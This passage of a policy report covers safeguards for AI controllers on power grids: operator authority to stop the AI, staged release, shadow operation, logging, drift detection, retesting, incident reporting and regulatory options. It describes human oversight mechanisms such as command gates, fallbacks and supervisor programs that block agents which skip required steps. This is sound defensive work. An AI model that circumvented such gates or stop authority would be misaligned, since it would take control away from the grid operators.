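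Scheduled manual shifts give operators practice with problems that a simulator leaves out, such as slow replies from power stations and faulty meters. The grid operator should schedule these shifts by crew, because a quarterly exercise may be enough to test the fallback but would give each of six crews a turn only every 18 months. The AI can keep running during a manual shift with its proposals hidden, so that staff can compare its choices with their own afterwards. Manual shifts should take place in conditions the crew can handle. They will raise fuel costs somewhat.

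Operators also need time to regain situational awareness in a real takeover. *Learning to run a power network with trust* describes a 2021 competition that required programs to warn operators early and took the operators' mental workload into account. The warnings mostly followed fixed rules, and the competition's organisers saw room for improvement. A useful handover message would include the limit at risk, the changes the AI has made in the last hour, and the commands still in progress.

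### Authority to stop the AI, and enough people to replace it

Operators need explicit authority to stop the AI without fear of punishment if the stop turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose an unnecessary stop adds $20,000 to generation costs and a blackout costs $40 million, as in the earlier liability example. Stopping is worthwhile if even one stop in 2,000 prevents a blackout. A manager who sees only the daily fuel bill will discourage stops that are worthwhile over ten years.

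Operators' written authority to stop the AI is weak protection by itself. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, the operators at FirstEnergy and its neighbours had the right and the duty to disconnect customers to save the grid, but the need had seldom arisen before, and none of them called for it. Their main problem was that they didn't understand the situation. Drills should therefore make operators practise deciding to stop the AI when the evidence is incomplete and a supervisor asks whether it is really necessary. Managers should review stops to learn from them, and also look into months in which nobody refused or stopped anything.

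The control room also needs enough staff to carry out the fallback. In the earlier example, one operator needed an hour to instruct 30 power stations by telephone. Finishing in 15 minutes would take four people for that task alone. If the AI lets two people run a normal day, the other two must be close enough to arrive in time. The example warning at 21 GW gave 25 minutes, so on-call staff who live 45 minutes away would arrive too late. The other two could do planning or training work in the same building on ordinary days. The business case for the AI shouldn't count their salaries as savings.

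## Releasing the system in stages and watching it afterwards

A newly tested AI system has never controlled the real grid, even when a command gate, a fallback and trained operators are in place. The grid operator can hand over control in stages and use live experience from each stage to help decide whether to start the next.

CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to move an AI system into production only after sufficient testing elsewhere, and to keep testing it once it is in production. They don't divide this process into stages, but the table shows one possible way to do so.

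| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Who signs | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation: the AI runs on live data, but nobody executes its commands | A year without unsafe proposals or failures on missing data | Head of the control room | An unsafe proposal, which returns the system to testing |
| Advice | The grid responds as predicted when operators follow the advice | Head of the control room | Operators follow advice that proves harmful |
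| Action on approval | Equipment carries out the commands correctly, and operators take long enough to check them | Executive responsible for running the grid | An unsafe proposal, or approvals too quick to be real checks |
| Action within narrow limits in one area | The AI causes no breach of an operating limit, and a live switch to the fallback succeeds | The same executive, after a review by engineers outside the project | A breach the AI caused, or any command that bypasses the gate |
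| Wider limits | The same record, renewed every year | The same executive | The same events, or drift |

The person who signs off on each new stage should be someone who will have to answer for a blackout, not the manager of the AI project. Returning to an earlier stage should need no signature, so that anyone on shift can order it.

Stages can also drag on. *Why AI Pilots Stall Without Operating Discipline*, a commentary in Power Magazine, argues that pilots without a clear path to operational use make managers, regulators and front-line staff sceptical. Each stage should therefore have an end date, on which the signer must approve the next stage, extend the current one for a stated reason, or cancel the project. The grid operator should set the thresholds before the stage begins, because a team behind schedule will be tempted to relax them.

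### What shadow operation leaves untested

Shadow operation resembles historical replay, but the data arrive live, with that day's delays, gaps and network layout, and nobody could have trained the model on them. Its basic weakness is the same as replay's, that the grid never responds to the AI's commands.

Suppose the AI is only proposing actions while the existing controller runs the grid, and at 13:00 it fails to propose lowering the voltage on a feeder as solar output climbs. The existing controller lowers it, so at 13:10 the AI starts from a normal voltage. The log shows one missed action, although under live control the voltage might have stayed too high for an hour. The log can also make the AI look worse than it is. If nobody carries out its proposal, the AI may repeat it every ten minutes, and the log shows six commands in an hour where one would have been enough.

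Engineers can partly fill this gap by starting a digital twin from the live state of the grid, applying the AI's commands to it for an hour, and then restarting it from the grid's current state. However, a twin usually models equipment as always carrying out commands.

That assumption failed in Switzerland. *Deployment of an Online Feedback Optimization Controller for Reactive Power Flow Optimization* (Ortmann, Rubin and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that the distribution company AEW put into live operation in December 2022. The controller, a conventional optimiser and not a learned model, adjusts the reactive power of 16 solar inverters. At low output, the inverters' reactive power moved in the opposite direction to the order, because older rules required them to follow such orders only above 5% of rated power. The inverters also took about four minutes to respond, so a voltage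 violation could have lasted that long, although the technical standard cited in the paper allows one minute. Shadow operation would have revealed neither problem, because the inverters would have received no orders.

In the live trial, Ortmann and colleagues also could not evaluate the controller's ability to correct voltages outside the limits, because none occurred. An uneventful year is weak evidence at any stage, so the conditions for advancing should include a minimum number of difficult situations that the system has faced.

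### A worked example: one voltage controller on one feeder

The thresholds in this example are illustrative. The controller is the one described earlier, which works behind a voltage relay and may move a transformer by one step, or 1.25% of nominal voltage, every ten minutes. It makes 144 decisions a day, or 52,560 a year, but proposes a change only about ten times a day.

| Stage | Length and seasons | Decisions | Advance if | Go back if |
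|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | 12 months from March, all seasons | 52,560 | No proposal would have taken the voltage outside the 5% band | One proposal would have done so |
| Advice | 3 months, spring | 13,248 | After 95% of the changes operators make on its advice, the voltage is within 0.5% of the prediction | One such change takes the voltage outside the band |
| Action on approval | 3 months, summer | 13,248 | Operators refuse no more than 18 of about 920 proposed changes | One proposal is unsafe, even if the operator refuses it |
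| Supervised action, one step either side of the normal setting | 12 months from September, all seasons | 52,560 | The controller causes no breach and responds correctly at least 50 times when the voltage is within 1% of a limit | It causes one breach, or the relay blocks it twice in 30 days |
| Unsupervised action, two steps either side | Yearly renewal | 52,560 a year | The previous year's record meets the same conditions | The same events occur |

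By the 3/n rule, a year of shadow operation without an unsafe proposal would put the failure rate below about 1 in 17,500. If each day counts as one trial, as in the storm tests, the same year would show only that the controller fails on fewer than about 1% of days.

Published results suggest this threshold is hard to meet. In simulation, the learned controller in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) broke voltage limits in 0.05% of test instances. At that rate, the feeder controller would make about 26 unsafe proposals in its shadow year. The largest reported deviation was only 0.4% of nominal voltage, so a grid operator could reasonably tolerate breaches that small and brief, as long as it decides to do so before seeing the count.

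The stages are long because they need to cover different seasons. The controller would make 30,000 decisions in seven months, enough in principle to check a target of 1 in 10,000, but those months might leave out the worst weather. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) simulated a 36-node network over twelve months. Without control, the voltage violation ratio rose above 0.3 on some days, with peaks in the third, fifth and eleventh months. A trial from the sixth month to the tenth would have missed those peaks. The learned controller kept violations near zero on most days, but the test days came from its best weeks, so this result is probably too favourable.

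At the approval stage, an unsafe AI can still have a good record on the grid, because customers notice nothing if operators refuse 20 dangerous commands. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) notes this problem in its own training results, which include actions that people corrected and so do not establish that the learned controller is safe alone. The example therefore counts an unsafe proposal against the controller even when an operator stops it.

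The retreat thresholds should not be so sensitive that staff learn to ignore them. If harmless relay blocks happen at random about once a year, sending the system back after a single block would interrupt it about once a year for no good reason. Two such blocks within 30 days would occur by chance only about once in 13 years.

Thirty months is a long time to spend on one transformer, and the relay limits the damage from most mistakes, so a grid operator could reasonably start the advice stage for the transformer after the first difficult season. For redispatch, the full year of shadow operation is worthwhile because a wrong command can affect a whole region.

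### Widening the limits

Success in a small area is weak evidence that a system will work in a larger one. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for learned grid controllers, tested several training methods on networks of different sizes. The best version of one method had an average survival rate of 99% on a 14-node network, but no more than 29% on harder networks with 36 and 118 nodes. These controllers were research programs, but the drop is large enough to justify new tests before each extension. Khuhro reports that the panel in Montreal similarly favoured validating an AI system separately for each use and each balancing area.

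The grid operator should widen one limit at a time, such as the number of feeders, the size of each change or the weather in which the system may act. If it widens all three together and performance drops, nobody will know which wider limit caused the drop.

Some problems appear only when several grid operators use AI. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which the whole grid's performance began to decline as more operators gained AI. Operators without AI struggled to understand the unexpected actions of those with it. A trial in one area can't reveal this problem, so the operator should tell its neighbours before widening the AI's limits and ask them afterwards whether the grid has become harder to predict.

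### Programmes that companies have published

No grid operator appears to have published the thresholds and results for a learned controller that went through all these stages. CAISO's outage assistant, Genie, comes closest, although it only gives advice. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan described a prototype with performance targets and a period of user testing, and said that every AI capability CAISO considers must pass testing, review and executive approval. Neither their account nor Khuhro's gives the targets, so another grid operator can copy the order of the steps but not the thresholds.

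In China, Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reported a trial closer to real control. "Pilot" can mean anything from shadow operation to live commands, so a buyer should ask which stage a pilot has reached.

*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for automated cyber defences. Staff first list the equipment and its connections, then stress-test the system in simulation and run it in an advisory mode before allowing any autonomous action. The paper also recommends including delays and staff workload in the simulation, because a system trained without them learns the wrong behaviour.

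### Logs that let engineers replay a decision

Dai and colleagues treat monitoring, with clear rules for escalation and fallback, as part of a grid AI's design. Monitoring depends on good logs, which many companies may lack. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) believes that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read and done, and why. This is one person's opinion, but grid operators can easily check whether it applies to their own systems.

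For each decision, the log should contain:

- the measurements the AI read, with their times and quality flags
- the hash of the model, and the settings, prompt and stored memory in use
- the proposal and the result the AI predicted
- the gate's verdict, and the name and response time of any operator who approved the command
- the command sent, the equipment's confirmation and the measured result.

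The log also has to show whether each meter was working. AEW's sensors send a new value only when the measurement changes by more than 1%, so an hour of unchanged voltage in the log could mean that the voltage was steady or that the meter had failed. A regular signal from each meter would show that it was still working.

Storing these records costs little, since the feeder controller would fill about half a gigabyte a year at 10 kilobytes per decision. Once a month, engineers can pick ten decisions at random, run the stored model on the stored measurements, and check that it produces the same proposals. If it doesn't, the log is incomplete or the model produces different outputs from the same input, and investigators would have the same difficulty reproducing decisions after an accident.

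Replaying a decision reproduces it but doesn't explain it. Engineers can get closer to the reason by changing one measurement at a time and seeing when the system's proposal changes.

### Detecting drift from inputs and from outcomes

One way to detect drift is to check whether the AI's inputs still resemble its training data. Engineers sort each measurement into bands and calculate

D = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

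Here e is a band's share of the training data and a is its share of recent data. Suppose the midday flow on the feeder was low 20% of the time during training, medium 60% and high 20%. New solar panels change these shares to 40%, 50% and 10%, which makes D about 0.23. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, values above 0.1 are worth investigating and values above 0.25 are a serious change. The comparison should use the same months of the year, or every winter will look like drift.

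The other way is to compare outcomes with predictions. CISA and its partners suggest statistical process control, which raises an alarm when results move outside their normal range. Suppose the feeder controller's voltage predictions have random errors of about 0.2% of nominal. The average error over 50 changes should then be about 0.2 / √50 = 0.028%. An average error more than three times as large, above 0.085%, is unlikely to be due to chance. At ten changes a day, engineers would have 50 results in five days.

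Input checks can give a warning before anything goes wrong, but they don't show whether a change in the inputs matters. They also miss changes in how the grid responds. If a technician replaces the transformer with one that has larger steps, the inputs may look normal while every command has too strong an effect. Outcome checks catch this, but only after the AI has acted, and they are slow to detect faults in rare conditions.

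*PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for learned grid controllers, contains an example of each problem. All the controllers it tested kept voltage violations at or near zero in familiar conditions. When the testers narrowed the permitted voltage band, the best learned controllers averaged 4.91 time steps with violations per run. An input check on voltage and demand might have missed this, because only the limits had changed. When demand rose instead, an input check would probably have raised an alarm, although the same controllers averaged only 0.23 steps with violations.

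In both cases, the learned controllers still did better than a conventional controller with a fixed rule, which averaged 5.97 steps with violations in the first case and 0.33 in the second. Switching to the fallback after a drift alarm can therefore make things worse. The grid operator should keep comparing the AI's proposals with the fallback's, so that it knows which is doing better when an alarm occurs. It could then respond to an input alarm by supervising the AI more closely, and move the system back a stage if outcomes are poor.

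The joint guidance recommends regular reviews with suppliers and operators but sets no interval. Engineers might check the feeder controller's drift charts weekly and review its limits every season and after any large new connection or near miss. They should be free to narrow the limits at any review, but to widen them only with the executive's signature.

### Which updates need a full retest?

Under the contract terms discussed earlier, the supplier can't change the model without the grid operator's consent. The operator still has to decide how much testing to require before agreeing to a change.

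| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| Security patch that leaves the model and its settings unchanged | Partial: replay stored decisions, expect identical proposals, and test the connections to equipment |
| New meter, or a correction to one part of the network records | Partial: scenarios involving that part, then a short shadow period |
| Retraining on newer data | Full, then shadow operation beside the old version |
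| New language model, prompt, stored memory or software tool | Full, then shadow operation beside the old version |
| Wider operating envelope, more equipment or a higher delegation level | Full, then a return to an earlier stage |

A retrained system needs a full retest, even when the new data cover only a week. Retraining can slightly change most of the numbers inside a neural network, and nobody can tell from the size of those changes which decisions will change. Suppose the new version agrees with the old one on 99.9% of last year's 52,560 decisions. They differ on about 53, and all 53 might fall in the same two storms. Engineers can examine those cases individually, but the comparison doesn't cover conditions that didn't occur last year.

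Some systems change without retraining. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an AI agent that studies new grid connections and improves by storing lessons in its prompt. A rule that required approval only after retraining would miss these changes. The grid operator should freeze stored lessons like these between approved releases and include them in the hash check.

Replacing the language model behind an agent is also a large change, even if the software around it stays the same. In *PowerDAG* (2026), a supervising program blocks an agent that skips a necessary step in a grid study and sends it a message listing what is missing. Agents received such a message in 1,178 runs and failed afterwards in only eight, all of which used smaller models. A grid operator that switched to a smaller model to save money could not assume its existing checks would work as well.

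Vendors are making AI models easier to update. Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* reports that a Siemens product for factories can retrain, validate and redeploy models on the customer's premises. Grid staff with a similar product could update a model more often than they could properly test it.

CISA and its partners encourage owners to keep refining their models with new data, but to validate them in simulation first. Khuhro warns against updating a control-room model "blindly in real time". The grid operator can follow both pieces of advice by collecting data continuously and releasing a new version perhaps twice a year, but the model may then be out of date for months. If the network changes too much in the meantime, the fallback should take over until the new version is ready.

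Stricter control of changes may prevent many incidents, although the evidence comes from ordinary IT. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reports that maintenance of State Grid Zhejiang's IT systems caused seven incidents in 2024 and none in the past year, after the company began requiring an AI agent to review code. A fall from seven to zero is unlikely to be chance, but the claim comes from the company, which may also have made other changes.

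### Reporting incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which the AI's command, or its failure to send one, contributes to an outage, damage or a breach of an operating limit. In a near miss, the gate, a relay, an operator or luck prevents the harm. Near misses are more common. The redispatch system in the purchase example was allowed one unsafe command in ten years, but at that rate the gate would stop about ten unsafe proposals every year. A grid operator that recorded only incidents might wait a decade for evidence that near misses could have provided in the first few months.

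The AI Act will require providers to report the most serious disruptions. The joint guidance sets no reporting deadlines, and those below are suggestions.

| Event | Whom to tell, and how fast |
|---|---|
| The AI contributes to an outage, damage or a breach of a limit | Affected neighbours at once, the supplier within 4 hours, the regulator within 24 hours |
| A command reaches equipment without passing the gate | The same, and the security team at once |
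| The gate, a relay or an operator stops an unsafe command | Engineers the same day, the supplier within a week, the regulator in a quarterly summary |
| The fallback takes over unexpectedly | Engineers the same day |

The supplier should warn other grid operators that run the same model, without naming the company that reported the fault. The first report can be short and list the cause as unknown, since a full explanation written within four hours would probably be wrong.

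### Returning the AI to service after a suspension

Staff should save a suspended system's logs, model file and memory before anyone restarts or updates it. Engineers can then replay the event with the exact version that was running. If a faulty meter was the cause, they repair the meter and add a check for that fault. If the model was the cause, they need to fully retest the corrected version.

The event should become a permanent test scenario, with many variations. Without the variations, a developer could train the model to handle that one event correctly and leave the underlying fault in place.

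A quiet period after a repair is poor evidence that the repair worked. Suppose a fault appeared once in 200 days of operation and the repair did nothing. The chance of another 200 days without the fault would still be e^(−1), or 37%. The grid operator would have to wait about 600 days to reduce that chance to 5%. Engineers should therefore reproduce the fault in simulation with the old version, then show that the new version handles the same conditions safely.

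The system should return at least one stage below the one it had reached, and the same executive should sign for its return. The feeder controller, for example, might act only with approval for three months that include the kind of weather in which it failed. If nobody can find the cause, the system should only give advice, or stay switched off if bad advice could also do harm. The same applies to every other feeder that uses the same version of the model.

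## Who should set the rules, and in what form

The safeguards described so far are voluntary, so one grid operator could adopt all of them while its neighbour on the same network adopts none. Binding rules could change that, but legislators and regulators would first have to decide what kind of rule to write, who checks compliance, and whether it should apply to one utility, a region, a country or several countries.

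### Detailed requirements, performance targets or a safety case

A detailed requirement tells the company what to install or do. For the redispatch system, it might require every command to pass through a gate on a separate computer. An inspector can check for the gate in an afternoon, and a small distribution company without AI specialists knows what it has to do. But detailed rules go out of date quickly. One written for neural networks in 2020 would probably have overlooked AI agents that change their behaviour by storing lessons in a prompt.

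Paperwork is a smaller problem. FERC estimates that nearly all American reliability standards together require about 1.1 million hours of it. If that is a yearly figure, it equals the work of about 550 full-time staff across the industry. In 2007, when FERC approved the first 83 standards, the estimate was 1.25 million hours.

Performance targets set a result and leave the method to the company. A supplier could meet the limit of 1 unsafe proposal in 10,000, for example, with a neural network, a conventional optimiser or both. Targets work well when inspectors can often observe the result. Voltage dips happen regularly, so inspectors can soon see which data centres comply with a rule to stay connected through them. An AI controller's worst failures are much rarer. In the earlier calculation, showing fewer than one unsafe command in ten years took about 3 million clean trials, nearly all of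 them in a simulator, so a regulator that accepted the result would mostly be relying on the simulator's accuracy.

The third form is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The grid operator writes it and has to defend it. For redispatch, the argument might be that the AI seldom proposes an unsafe command, the gate stops most of those, the grid has enough reserve to survive the rest, and the fallback works in time. Unlike a checklist, which would record only that the operator had installed a gate, a safety case lets a reviewer challenge the weakest step, for example by asking how many of the AI's errors come from data the gate also uses.

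A company can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recently completed safety case. The official review in 2009 found that a general assumption that the aircraft was safe after 30 years of flying had undermined the safety case. A grid operator whose AI had run without incident for five years could easily make the same mistake.

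Rules can combine these forms, as in FERC's March 2026 cyber security rules, which allow an exception for equally effective safeguards. For AI control, regulators could write detailed requirements for the few things that don't depend on the model, such as a separate gate, an off switch, a tested fallback and complete logs. They could also require a safety case with numerical targets for any function that acts without an operator's approval.

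### Self-assessment, an independent assessor or a licence

Self-assessment is cheap and quick, and nobody knows the network better than the company that runs it. The EU's AI Act uses this approach for AI in infrastructure. However, the assessors usually work for managers who want the project to succeed.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that approval can go wrong even when a regulator formally gives it. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. A panel of international regulators concluded in 2019 that the agency had not known enough about what the software did to assess it independently. The weak approval also caused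 a long delay, because American airlines could not fly the aircraft for 20 months.

An independent assessor has less reason to approve a bad system and may recognise a flaw it has seen in another company's control room. The reliability coordinator that reviews automatic schemes under PRC-012 already does similar work and understands the grid. It is difficult to find assessors who understand both the grid and machine learning, and to keep them independent of the companies that pay them. A regulator could help protect that independence by choosing the assessor and billing the company.

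A licensing requirement lets the regulator refuse a system, which matters most when that system could black out a region. Licensing can also be very slow. NuScale, an American company, applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for certification of a small reactor at the end of 2016, and the certification took effect in February 2023. The company said preparing its application cost over $500 million. By then it wanted to sell a version that produced 77 MW instead of 50 MW, which needed a second approval, granted in May 2025. The case is evidence about cost and delay but not about safety, because nobody has built a plant to the first design.

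A grid operator that updated its model twice a year would go through about 12 versions in the time NuScale's first certification took. A licence for AI control should therefore cover the use rather than a particular model version. It should specify the function, the equipment, the limits on commands, the gate and the procedure for testing new versions. The operator could replace the model under that procedure, but would need a new licence to widen the limits, add equipment or raise the delegation level. Without that requirement, the system could gain authority after approval, as Boeing's software did during development.

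The kind of approval should depend on the worst command the system can send. A voltage controller behind a relay could run unsupervised after a self-assessment, but a supplier that wants to install it on 500 lines should need an independent assessment. A system that redispatches power within a narrow band would also need an independent assessment. Licences make sense for systems whose worst command could cause an imbalance larger than the grid's reserves can cover.

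### Can audits of AI developers replace approval?

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which concerns audits of AI developers. Such an audit can examine how a developer tests its models, protects the model files and responds to incidents. A grid operator cannot easily check these things itself, and one good audit could spare hundreds of customers from asking the same questions.

An audit of the developer can't replace approval of a particular grid use. The auditor doesn't know which breakers the model can open, whether the gate has the right line ratings, or how long the fallback takes on a hot day. A model from an excellent developer could still send a dangerous command if a utility gave it an outdated map of the network. Audits aimed at the developers of the largest general-purpose models would also miss many grid controllers, which are small models that specialist companies train by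 reinforcement learning.

Aviation regulators similarly require one certificate for an engine and another for the aircraft that uses it. A safety case for a switching assistant could cite a developer audit as evidence about the language model, as long as the audit covered the version in use.

### What RAND's simulations found

The decline in overall grid performance in the RAND simulations mentioned earlier is one argument for setting rules above the level of the single utility. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), describes the simulations in detail. Its "operators" are power generation companies and load aggregators (which manage consumption for groups of customers), not control rooms.

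Each generator chooses how much to produce, and each aggregator how much to consume. Every player pursues its own payoff, but all of them pay a penalty when supply and demand don't match. The measure of overall performance is

W = benefit from consumption − cost of generation − λ × |mismatch|

where λ is a number large enough to make players care about the mismatch. At each step, the program randomly picks one player to revise its choice, unless a communication fault has cut that player off. The player takes action a with probability

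exp(T × u(a)) / sum of exp(T × u) over all actions on its menu

Here u is the player's own payoff, and a higher T makes the player more likely to choose the best action. Bad actions always keep a small probability. If T × u is 5 lower for each of 20 worse actions than for the best one, the player will choose one of those 20 about 12% of the time. With only two such actions, the figure is 1.3%.

Tapia and colleagues represented AI as four separate advantages: the ability to choose any action, when other players could choose only actions close to their current one; more frequent turns; fewer communication faults; and a higher T. They gave each advantage to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 players of each type, and also to six players of only one type. They ran each combination 50 times for 1,000 steps, for a total of 1,400 runs.

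Only the full menu caused the slip. The best possible W was close to zero. The table gives approximate values in the model's own units.

| Who could choose from the full menu | Result |
|---|---|
| One generator and one aggregator | W rises slowly to an average of −15,000 |
| Three of each | W rises faster, to an average of −16,000 |
| Six, ten or twelve of each | W rises fastest, but more runs drift towards a poor state near −4.5 million as adoption grows |
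| Nobody | W settles at about −970,000 |

Players with the full menu sometimes made very large mistakes. The next player often couldn't correct them because it was the wrong type, couldn't change its output enough, or made its own mistake. Players with short menus made only small mistakes, and keeping mistakes small helped stabilise the system.

### Why this supports rules above the single utility

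In the simulation, the first few companies to adopt AI would each have truthfully reported an improvement after testing it. None of them could have learned from its own trial that the total would fall once many companies had adopted it. A regional body could count the systems in use, simulate them together and limit how far each may move in one step.

The inference is weaker because the simulation contains no AI, only players with more actions to choose from, who make mistakes at random. Tapia and colleagues describe adding one advantage at a time, so players with every action available were no better at avoiding bad ones than the others. Real AI systems might have more options and also make fewer mistakes. The model also leaves out overloaded lines, cascading failures and a grid operator that can order several companies to act together. Tapia and colleagues say such coordination might allow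 recovery.

They also could not fully reproduce the earlier study their model builds on, so the poor state may partly reflect their choice of parameters. Their remedy, restricting everybody's menu, prevented the worst outcome but left W about 65 times further from zero than when one player of each type had the full menu.

The paper is therefore weak evidence for a conclusion that has better support elsewhere. All generators on an interconnected grid share one frequency, and a flaw in one supplier's model can appear in several control rooms in the same hour. A company that tests only its own system will not see the effects of either.

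### Which level should do what

Tapia and colleagues propose that energy companies oversee their own AI, regional agencies identify where on the grid AI is safe and useful, and national authorities set standards. This division seems sensible because a utility knows its own equipment and can react within a day, but it can't judge the effect on its neighbours and has a conflict of interest.

Regional bodies can adapt rules to their own networks. FERC chose this approach in June 2026 when it told six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large customers such as data centres. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that the six filings use similar tools but differ on costs and on when a customer's supply may be reduced. It would be equally reasonable for regions to set different operating envelopes for AI, because they face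 different hazards, such as ice storms in New England and heatwaves in California. Regional differences in the definition of an unsafe command would be harder to justify, since they would make test results impossible to compare and force suppliers to prove the same thing six times.

A national authority can set those definitions and compel reluctant companies to follow them. In the United States, it would still not cover the whole grid, because states oversee local distribution, where AI already issues commands. The same division of authority causes disputes over data centres. According to Mondaq's *FERC Launches Section 206 Proceeding Targeting ISO-NE’s Treatment Of Large Loads*, FERC welcomed state efforts but claimed exclusive authority over parts of the process for connecting data centres to the transmission system. A state commission could avoid a similar dispute over AI by adopting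 the national definitions and tests for its distribution companies.

International bodies are best suited to handle test methods and incident reports, since suppliers sell the same model in many countries and a fault found in Spain may also exist in Texas. They are a poor choice for approvals, because governments are unlikely to send detailed maps of their grids to a foreign reviewer and an international body would have no power to switch anything off.

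### The data-centre standards as a test of speed

NERC's new standards for data centres show how quickly the American process can move. They regulate AI facilities as loads, meaning customers that draw power, and do not cover AI used to control the grid. The concern is that many computers can disconnect at once when the voltage dips, which leaves the grid with too much generation and can make frequency and voltage unstable.

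| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | About 1,500 MW of data-centre load disappears almost at once after a line fault in the eastern grid |
| August 2024 | NERC sets up a task force |
| September 2025 | NERC issues its first formal alert, asking companies to assess their preparedness |
| 18 March 2026 | A NERC committee authorises a proposal for new standards |
| 4 May 2026 | NERC issues an alert at its highest level, with seven actions |
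| 16 July 2026 | FERC orders NERC to file standards by 31 December |
| 22 July 2026 | 3,800 MW of load trips in Northern Virginia |
| 9 to 18 September 2026 | First ballots |
| By 15 October 2026 | The final ballot passes |
| November 2026 | NERC files its proposal with FERC |

The dates up to May 2026 come mainly from POWER Magazine and from FERC's July order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026). *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports the July trip, the largest of its kind in the history of PJM, which runs the transmission grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states. The dates of the first ballots are from NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026). The last two steps are from *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) and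 *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

Drafting, voting and filing took about eight months, which is fast. NERC shortened the planned comment period from 45 days to 30. But 28 months passed between the 2024 event and the filing, and FERC still has to approve the standards before they become binding. The cyber security standard CIP-003-11 went before the board in December 2024 (NERC, 2024), and FERC approved it 15 months later.

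FERC's deadline probably helped. NERC already intended to file by the end of 2026, but FERC said in its July order that the matter needed "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". But deadlines don't always speed up the work. In October 2023, FERC ordered new standards for solar plants, wind farms and batteries, in several stages. Three of them needed two-thirds of the vote but won only 35% to 42% at their first ballot in May 2025, according to NERC's *Standards, Compliance, and Enforcement Bulletin* (2025). FERC approved that group in February 2026, but Texas RE, which monitors compliance in Texas, reported that the next group was still being drafted in August.

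The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM filed its own rules in November on keeping data centres connected during disturbances. A region can thus act while NERC's national standard is still awaiting approval.

### Could the same process regulate AI as a controller?

FERC appears to have the legal power to order a standard on AI control. Section 215 lets it order a standard on "a specific matter", and grid operators are already registered with NERC. Registration would therefore be easier than for data centres, for which NERC had to write new criteria. National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) notes that the law can reach large customers because it covers "all users, owners and operators" of the bulk power system. An AI supplier is normally none of these, so the duties would still fall on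 the grid operator.

Technical standards would be harder to write for AI control than for data centres. Engineers can measure how many megawatts a data centre drops and how quickly. The proposed standards apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100,000 volts or more, so a company can tell from its own meters and diagrams whether it is covered. But a single server could send commands to every power station in a region while using far less than 50 MW. A standard for AI control would need to define its scope by the equipment the system can command and how large an effect its worst command could have.

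NERC also had recorded disturbances to show voters why action was urgent. No comparable public record exists of grid failures caused by learned controllers. The most similar software project, NERC's work on the risks of third-party cloud services, suggests a slower pace. It has a project number from 2023, and Coyne (2026), in *Standards Update*, lists it as still at the informal comment stage in August 2026.

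Grid companies that vote on a standard can spot requirements that would fail in practice, but they would also be voting on limits to their own freedom. FERC could reduce this problem by ordering a standard on a few named subjects, with a deadline, and rejecting the draft if it is weak.

A first phase could require an inventory of AI systems that issue commands, a separate gate, a fallback and incident reports. It could also amend the definition behind PRC-012 to cover controllers with learned triggers, which might otherwise escape review because their triggers were not "predetermined". NERC could make these changes without deciding how many trials are enough. A second phase could cover failure rates and rules for retraining, once the first had produced some evidence.

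### How cost recovery shapes adoption

Customers normally pay for a regulated utility's AI system through their bills, but the utility's profit depends on how the regulator classifies the cost. A simplified version of the usual American formula is

allowed revenue = O + D + T + r × B

O is operating expenses, D depreciation, T taxes, B the value of the utility's investments after depreciation, and r the permitted rate of return. The utility recovers its operating expenses without profit, while its investments earn a return for lenders and shareholders.

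Suppose a utility can relieve a congested line by building another for $100 million, or by paying $5 million a year for AI software that uses the existing line better. At a 7% return, the utility earns $7 million on the new line in its first year and nothing on the subscription. If the line lasts 40 years, customers would pay about $9.5 million for it that year, before taxes, compared with $5 million for the software. The utility therefore has a reason to reject AI that would benefit its customers.

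The incentive can also favour AI too much. Regulators typically set prices for several years at a time, so a utility that cuts control-room staff keeps the savings until the next review, even though it may need those staff for the fallback. The independent meters, test teams and manual shifts that make AI safer are also partly operating expenses, so a utility may see them as easy savings.

Regulators could let the utility earn the same return on software as on equipment, and approve the cost of an AI system only together with the cost of its safeguards. They should also let the utility recover these costs from customers during shadow operation, the year in which the AI runs without controlling anything. Many regulators let utilities charge customers only for equipment that is in service and useful, and applying that test strictly would encourage companies to rush through that year. Early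 recovery would mean that customers pay for projects that fail, but a cap on trial spending would limit this cost.

### Who answers to the public after a blackout

Contracts can divide liability between the grid operator and its supplier, but customers are not parties to those contracts. In the earlier example, a wrong command cut off 1,000 MW for four hours and cost customers $40 million. If the utility loses $50 for each megawatt-hour it doesn't sell, its own loss is $200,000, or 0.5% of what customers lose.

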